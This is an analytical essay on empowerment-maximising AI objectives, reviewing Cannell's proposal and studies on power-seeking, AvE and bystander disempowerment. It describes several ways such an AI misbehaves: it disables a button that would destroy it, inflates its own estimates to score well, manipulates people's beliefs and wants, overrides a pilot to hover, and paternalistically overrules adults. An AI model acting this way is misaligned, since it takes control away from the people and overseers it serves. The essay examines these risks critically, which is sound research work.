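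They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a world model that is convenient but inaccurate, particularly about human behaviour. Under the menu formula, with forty yoghurts on offer and β at 2, the shopper's measured power is 0.02 bits. If the AI's estimate of her β drifted up to 5, that figure would rise to 4.65 bits, although nothing in the shop had changed. An AI whose objective depends on its own estimate of people's competence can therefore score well by raising the estimate. A separate system that learned only to predict people accurately might reduce this risk, since it would be penalised for the wrong predictions that an inflated estimate produces.

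The list of goals can distort the measure too. If it has forty entries for yoghurt flavours and one for good health, the AI will prioritise the flavours over health. Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write the list. But someone still has to choose how finely the world model divides up those states, and that choice affects which of a person's options count most.

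Other risks concern what the AI might do to increase people's power as the formula measures it. It might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs led them to cooperate better. It might acquire more power than it hands over, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI usually leaves a pause button working, but disables a button that would destroy it unless people are very unlikely to press it. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including the human model it relies on.

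### Where the model of people would come from

In both papers, the goal-conditioned human policy is an input. In the simulation, the researchers could produce it easily because they assigned the goals themselves. With real people, an AI has records of what they did, but usually not of what they were trying to do.

Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring people's actual goals partly because goals change and behaviour may not identify them. But a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and returns behaviour, so it corresponds to the planner in the equation behaviour = planner(reward function). Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward function. An AI that leaves out the reward function but needs the planner still has that problem.

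The man with the crisps shows how. What the AI can observe is how often he eats them, which is

P(eats) = P(wants to) × P(eats if he wants to) + P(doesn't want to) × P(eats if he doesn't want to).

He eats them on 95 evenings out of 100. He may want them on those 95 evenings and always do as he wants, or he may never want them and give in on 95. Both accounts fit the record equally well, but they contain different goal-conditioned policies, so he has a different amount of power under each.

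Suppose the AI can leave the bag on the table or put it in a cupboard. The cupboard is slightly inconvenient, so when he wants the crisps, he eats them only 95% of the time. On the second account, the cupboard also helps him resist, so when he wants to leave the crisps alone, he succeeds 70% of the time. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, his power is as follows.

| Account of the man | Bag on the table | Bag in the cupboard | What the AI does |
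|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the crisps on 95 evenings and always does as he wants | 1.00 bits | 0.93 bits | Leaves the bag out |
| Never wants them and gives in on 95 evenings | 0.004 bits | 0.48 bits | Puts the bag away |

The AI never asks what the man wants tonight, but its actions depend on whether eating the crisps was a lapse. Moving the bag and watching him would help distinguish these two accounts, but other accounts would still fit his behaviour.

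The stairs are a much easier case. A researcher can put a toy in one of the rooms, see which way the child sets off and count the falls. Hardly anyone would suggest that the child meant to fall. Where people's aims are this plain, ordinary observation can supply the policy, and Cannell's confidence in a better world model looks justified. Many physical dangers are probably like this, including the electrical sockets in the original thread.

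The AI would need some other source of information about temptation and regret. It could use data from tasks in which people's goals are known, as Shah and colleagues' first method did when it learned a planner from tasks with known rewards. For example, chess players are mostly trying to win, and participants in an experiment can earn money for reaching a target. Such data could show how often people miscalculate, forget or run out of time, but would be a weaker guide to temptation, as in the crisps example. A man whom a researcher pays to leave a bag of crisps alone for an hour has a different reason to resist from a man who wants to lose weight, and may find it far easier.

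Engineers could also simply choose the human model, as Heitzig and Potham deliberately do in part. Their 2025 version assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say they include this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Such a cautious assumption may be good enough for deciding how many options to list or whether to ask for confirmation, where small errors do little harm. In the case of the crisps, though, choosing the model means deciding whether the man has a weakness.

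The 2026 paper also suggests a compromise with assistance games, in which the AI gives more weight to the goals that a person's behaviour makes more likely. The same human model would then do both jobs. Suppose the AI starts out giving a 50% chance that the man wants the crisps tonight, and then sees him eat them. If its model is that he always does as he wants, it becomes certain that he wanted them. If its model is that he gives in 95% of the time when he doesn't want them, its confidence rises only to 51%.

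## Whether more options are what people want

An AI that perfectly predicted when the man gives in to the crisps would still serve him badly if it used those predictions to give him options he didn't want. Cannell assumes that nearly everyone wants options in the long run, because people with very different aims need much the same things first. AI researchers have proved a similar result, but about agents that gather power for themselves.

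### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Their results cover models with a finite number of states and actions. They define the agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

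power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − r(s)].

Here r(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. Subtracting r(s) leaves out the current reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2. One that can settle in the better of two states has 2/3, and one that can settle in the best of k states has k/(k + 1).

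The main results describe what an optimal agent would do. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another door leads to two, and the agent must stay for good in the room it picks. The agent could rank the three rooms in six ways, and in four of them its favourite is behind the second door. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for any environment with the right symmetry, which roughly means that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have this symmetry, because shutdown leaves the agent with only one possible state.

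"Most" in these theorems refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, not to the goals that people actually have. An agent that cares only about the single room should go there, and if we averaged over such agents, the single room would have the most power. The main results also assume that the agent acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to trained systems for later work. Their measure also differs from empowerment, which is a channel capacity, and they argue that it gives sensible answers in some situations where empowerment doesn't.

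Even for an optimal agent, the action that brings more power can be the wrong one more often than not. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which the agent's power is 3/4 after one action and 2/3 after another, but the first action is best with a probability of only 1/3. The same figures arise in a simple journey. Suppose a one-way road runs through towns A, B and C, in that order, and a woman can join it at A or B and settle in any town she reaches. Her power is 3/4 if she joins at A, which keeps all three towns open, and 2/3 if she joins at B. But if she plans for the long term, she should join at A only if she likes A best, because otherwise going through A just delays her.

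### Power for someone else

A short detour matters little to the woman over a long life, so the example doesn't refute Cannell, who claims only that the two kinds of plan become similar over long horizons. The larger problem comes after she arrives in A. Suppose she likes C best. Moving to B would leave her with two towns and moving to C would leave her with one, so an AI that maximised her options would keep her in A. The figure of 3/4 assumed that she could leave A. If the AI keeps her in A, her life is worth 1/2 to her, averaged over all the tastes she might have, the same as if she had never had a choice.

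An agent that gathers power for itself uses that power when its goal requires it. Turner and colleagues build this into their definition of power, since V(s) is the value the agent gets by using its options as well as possible. An AI whose final goal is someone else's power never has a reason to let that person use it up. The person may also use their power badly. For example, someone who picks a town at random can expect a value of 1/2 no matter how many towns there are.

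The theorems also don't support the converse that Cannell needs, which is that an AI can serve most goals by maximising power. They show only that most goals make power worth seeking. The reasoning carries over fairly well to an AI that increases people's power once and then leaves them to use it, but it fails for an AI that keeps pursuing the same objective.

### Saving and never spending

Cannell concedes that an AI devoted to people's long-term power would oppose some of their spending, such as the $100 meal. But in a reply under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. In his examples, money spent on an evening with friends buys social ties, and a submarine trip gives the traveller a story to share.

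For the conflicts that remain, matching the AI's discount factor (γ) to the person's seems to help less than Cannell hopes. A lower γ makes the AI more willing to trade options in ten years for options this year, but eating an expensive meal alone at home doesn't add options in any year. An AI that counts only options would therefore oppose it at any γ above zero.

If the AI also uses a learned model of short-term wants, as Cannell proposes, it needs an exchange rate between wants and options. Suppose a holiday is worth 10 units to a woman and leaves her with 0.2 bits less power in every later year. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted loss adds up to about 20 bits, so the AI should approve the holiday only if a bit is worth less than about 0.5 units to her. With γ at 0.9, the loss is 1.8 bits and the threshold rises to about 5.6 units.

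The definition of empowerment includes neither the exchange rate nor the value of the holiday. The AI would need reward inference to estimate both, so it would again have to distinguish what she wants from her mistakes.

### Changing what people want

In a comment under Cannell's essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes takes the objection further, arguing that the AI would also have reason to make him want to hoard. The AI could spend Monday gathering resources and give them to him on Tuesday, which would be good for him. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing him to be hungrier for power, so that he gathers more for himself from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes doesn't see how the formula would favour the first over the second. Another commenter compares people's values to rivers that all reach the same ocean, because the AI would turn anyone, whether an ordinary human or a pure sadist, into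 a person who wanted only power.

Whether the AI has an incentive to change what a person wants depends on how it measures power. Channel capacity at a single moment doesn't depend on her wants, so changing them wouldn't increase it. But Cannell's formula adds up power along the course the AI expects events to take, which is how an AI using it can recommend a fence on the stairs. Her wants affect that course, so changing them could increase the total.

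In the three-town example, the woman has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits for each year she spends in A, 1 bit for each year in B and none in C. With γ at 0.99, a life in A totals about 158 bits, while moving on each year until she reaches C totals only about 2.6. The same calculation that leads an AI to protect a toddler from a fall therefore gives it a reason to change this woman's mind. If it could persuade her to love A, it would gain about 156 bits, even though her wish to live in C isn't a mistake.

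Cannell replies that an AI with abilities far beyond ours would do better to create wealth for people than to make them better earners, at least until people can transfer their minds to computers. He expects any later changes to people's minds to be in their long-term interest. He also thinks that much of what we enjoy, including fun, serves empowerment. The AI would have to keep each person recognisably the same, or it would be empowering somebody else.

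The point about wealth doesn't answer the case of the towns, because the woman's problem isn't that she earns too little. The requirement to preserve identity is more promising, but the commenter who wrote about the rivers objects that the AI would still look for the most power-loving person who passed its test for being her. The objection seems right. People remain themselves through large changes of taste, so a test strict enough to protect her love of C would have to specify which of her tastes matter.

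Cannell adds that competition between uploaded minds would push them towards valuing power whatever the AI did. Even if he is right, that wouldn't justify an AI in speeding up the change.

He has also suggested tying the objective to a date. If an AI maximised people's power in 2048, its objective wouldn't depend on how they used that power in 2049, and Byrnes accepts that this would avoid the particular problem he raised. But the AI would still oppose people using up their power before 2048, and for some people that would be too late.

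### Commitments that people can't undo

People sometimes want to give up options. One commenter mentions environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree during a protest, and argues that we want to be able to commit to a decision and accept its consequences. A more common example is having a child, which many parents want even though it permanently rules out many other plans.

The issue is most serious when someone has a considered wish to die. A commenter imagines living fully for five hundred years and then deciding that she has had enough. Cannell answers that an AI working solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up, which he considers an advantage of his proposal. He argues that someone whose despair came from a sudden brain injury would earlier have wanted protection from it, and that nearly everyone who is suffering would rather end the suffering than their life.

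This argument is strong wherever relief is possible, and most people would want an AI to protect someone in a crisis. It is weaker for a terminally ill person who has long wished to die and whose pain no treatment relieves. Another commenter points out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and considers it the moral choice in some situations. An AI that measured only power would treat the two people alike, because death reduces the power of both to zero. To treat them differently, it would have to judge which wish is a mistake.

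### The lander that hovered

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested an empowering assistant, first with simulated people and then with real ones. The name stands for "assistance via empowerment". They trained the assistant on

reward = task reward + weight × (the person's empowerment).

The task reward covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

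In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from their movements. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

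| How the assistant chose what to do | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, true one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

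When goal inference failed, the assistant had put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowering assistant avoided this problem because it didn't guess the goal, though the person took nearly twice as many steps from the centre as with an assistant given a correct short list of goals. These are good results for an assistant that doesn't know what someone is aiming at. The simulations didn't test human error, because the simulated person always headed straight for the goal.

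In the second test, real people played Lunar Lander with a copilot that could change their commands. Empowerment takes too long to compute exactly during play, so Du and colleagues simulated random actions and measured how much the craft's final states varied. The copilot learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often. But when the researchers gave the empowerment term too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

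A commenter under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* takes the hovering as evidence that human empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell attributes it only to a badly set parameter, since the copilot helped at other settings. He adds that the game is too short to test his claim. If fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after touching down, a safe landing would leave the pilot more options than hovering.

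To compare the two readings, suppose landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and every step in the air adds one unit of measured control. With 500 steps left and no discounting, hovering earns more than landing at once if the weight on control is above 0.4. Cannell's reading is convincing in a game, where designers know what a landing is worth and can lower the weight until the craft comes down.

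Outside a game, setting the weight requires knowing how much the person wants to land, the kind of knowledge empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. A longer horizon helps only if what the person wants also leads to more options later, so it wouldn't help a pilot who wants to land and give up flying. The hovering therefore seems to reveal a flaw in the objective, which designers can hide by tuning the weight when they already know the goal.

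### One person's options at another's expense

A commenter points out that a person may also turn down power because they want others to have it, or because they know it would corrupt their own values. An AI that maximised one person's options would ignore both reasons.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how such an AI affects people it isn't serving. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal and got a new one whenever they reached it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead and another to help the user reach an inferred goal, and neither objective included the bystander.

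The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability.

| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
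|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goal never appeared. The assistant gained nothing by moving the boxes, so it left the bystander there.

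The results partly favour empowerment. In total, the empowering assistant disempowered the bystander in 157 of the 400 layouts and the goal-inferring assistant did so in 264, although the difference was clear only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant's estimates already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. If they are right, even a very crude model of the bystander offered some protection.

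The percentages are measured against an assistant that moves boxes at random. Such an assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so part of the measured harm is help that the trained assistant failed to give. The percentages also don't show how much power each bystander lost. The experiments use small artificial worlds whose simulated people never adapt to the assistant, but they still show that maximising one person's options can reduce another's without any intention to harm.

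One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts where people had to collect a key before reaching a goal. The original empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. The researchers weighted both people equally and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

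Cannell prefers to empower humanity as a whole, or agents more broadly. He acknowledges that adding up everyone's power may require some solution to the problem of how societies make decisions. An AI that doesn't need to know what people want would still need a rule for whose options matter more when they conflict.

### Who decides that a choice is a mistake

Most people accept a fence that keeps a small child off the stairs, because the child doesn't know about the danger of falling. Adults often do know the risks they take. Suppose a climber wants to try a route that kills one in a thousand climbers who attempt it, and the AI agrees with her about that figure. An AI that judges her choices by how many future options they leave her would try to keep her off the mountain, because the climb could end all her options and reaching the top would add none. The same AI might encourage her to take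 a job with twice the risk of death, because the pay would give her more options.

The AI is right about the mountain but has left out how much the climb matters to her, so better forecasts wouldn't change its verdict. Cannell's appeal to the AI's better world model works for the toddler on the staircase because nearly everyone agrees about what matters there. An AI that used the same reasoning with the climber would treat her as ignorant when she only has different priorities.

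There is still a good case for protecting adults from some of their choices. Many ask for protection, as gamblers do when they sign up to schemes that bar them from casinos. Some harms are permanent, so the person can't learn from the mistake and choose better next time. An AI often can't stay neutral either. In the cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is more prominent, so an AI that arranges the counter influences him whatever it does. If it knows that one arrangement will probably make him ill, ignoring this doesn't seem respectful.

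An AI that is allowed to overrule adults for their own good can do great harm if it is wrong about what is good for them. A widely used assistant could impose the same error on millions of people, while an overprotective parent affects only one family. The people overruled by the AI might also find the error hard to correct, since it could treat their objections as further evidence of poor judgement.

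Sugden's opportunity criterion counts a wider range of options as a benefit to a person whether or not her choices are consistent, so it avoids classifying choices as mistakes. If she takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, a cafeteria that offers both serves her well, and nobody has to work out which she really wanted.

Sugden's criterion resembles Cannell's proposal, but the two treat her choices differently. Sugden's criterion concerns the options she can choose from and leaves her responsible for what she does with them. If she uses some up, she has still had the benefit of choosing. An AI that maximises her future options counts the same choice as a loss and has a reason to prevent it. By Sugden's standard the climber's route should stay open, so his defence of opportunity does not support an AI that would close it.

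The criterion suits adults who can take responsibility for their choices, but not toddlers. It gives no clear answer for people who want to restrict their own future choices, because leaving them free to make a binding decision on Saturday takes away their option to settle the matter on Friday.

A commenter on Cannell's essay proposes that the AI suggest ways for people to empower themselves and never act without their permission. This would let an assistant warn the climber about loose rock and then leave the decision to her. It works less well if the poker player tells his assistant on Saturday to keep his limit at £50 whatever he says later, then withdraws the instruction on Friday night. Both instructions are his, so requiring his permission doesn't settle which one to follow.
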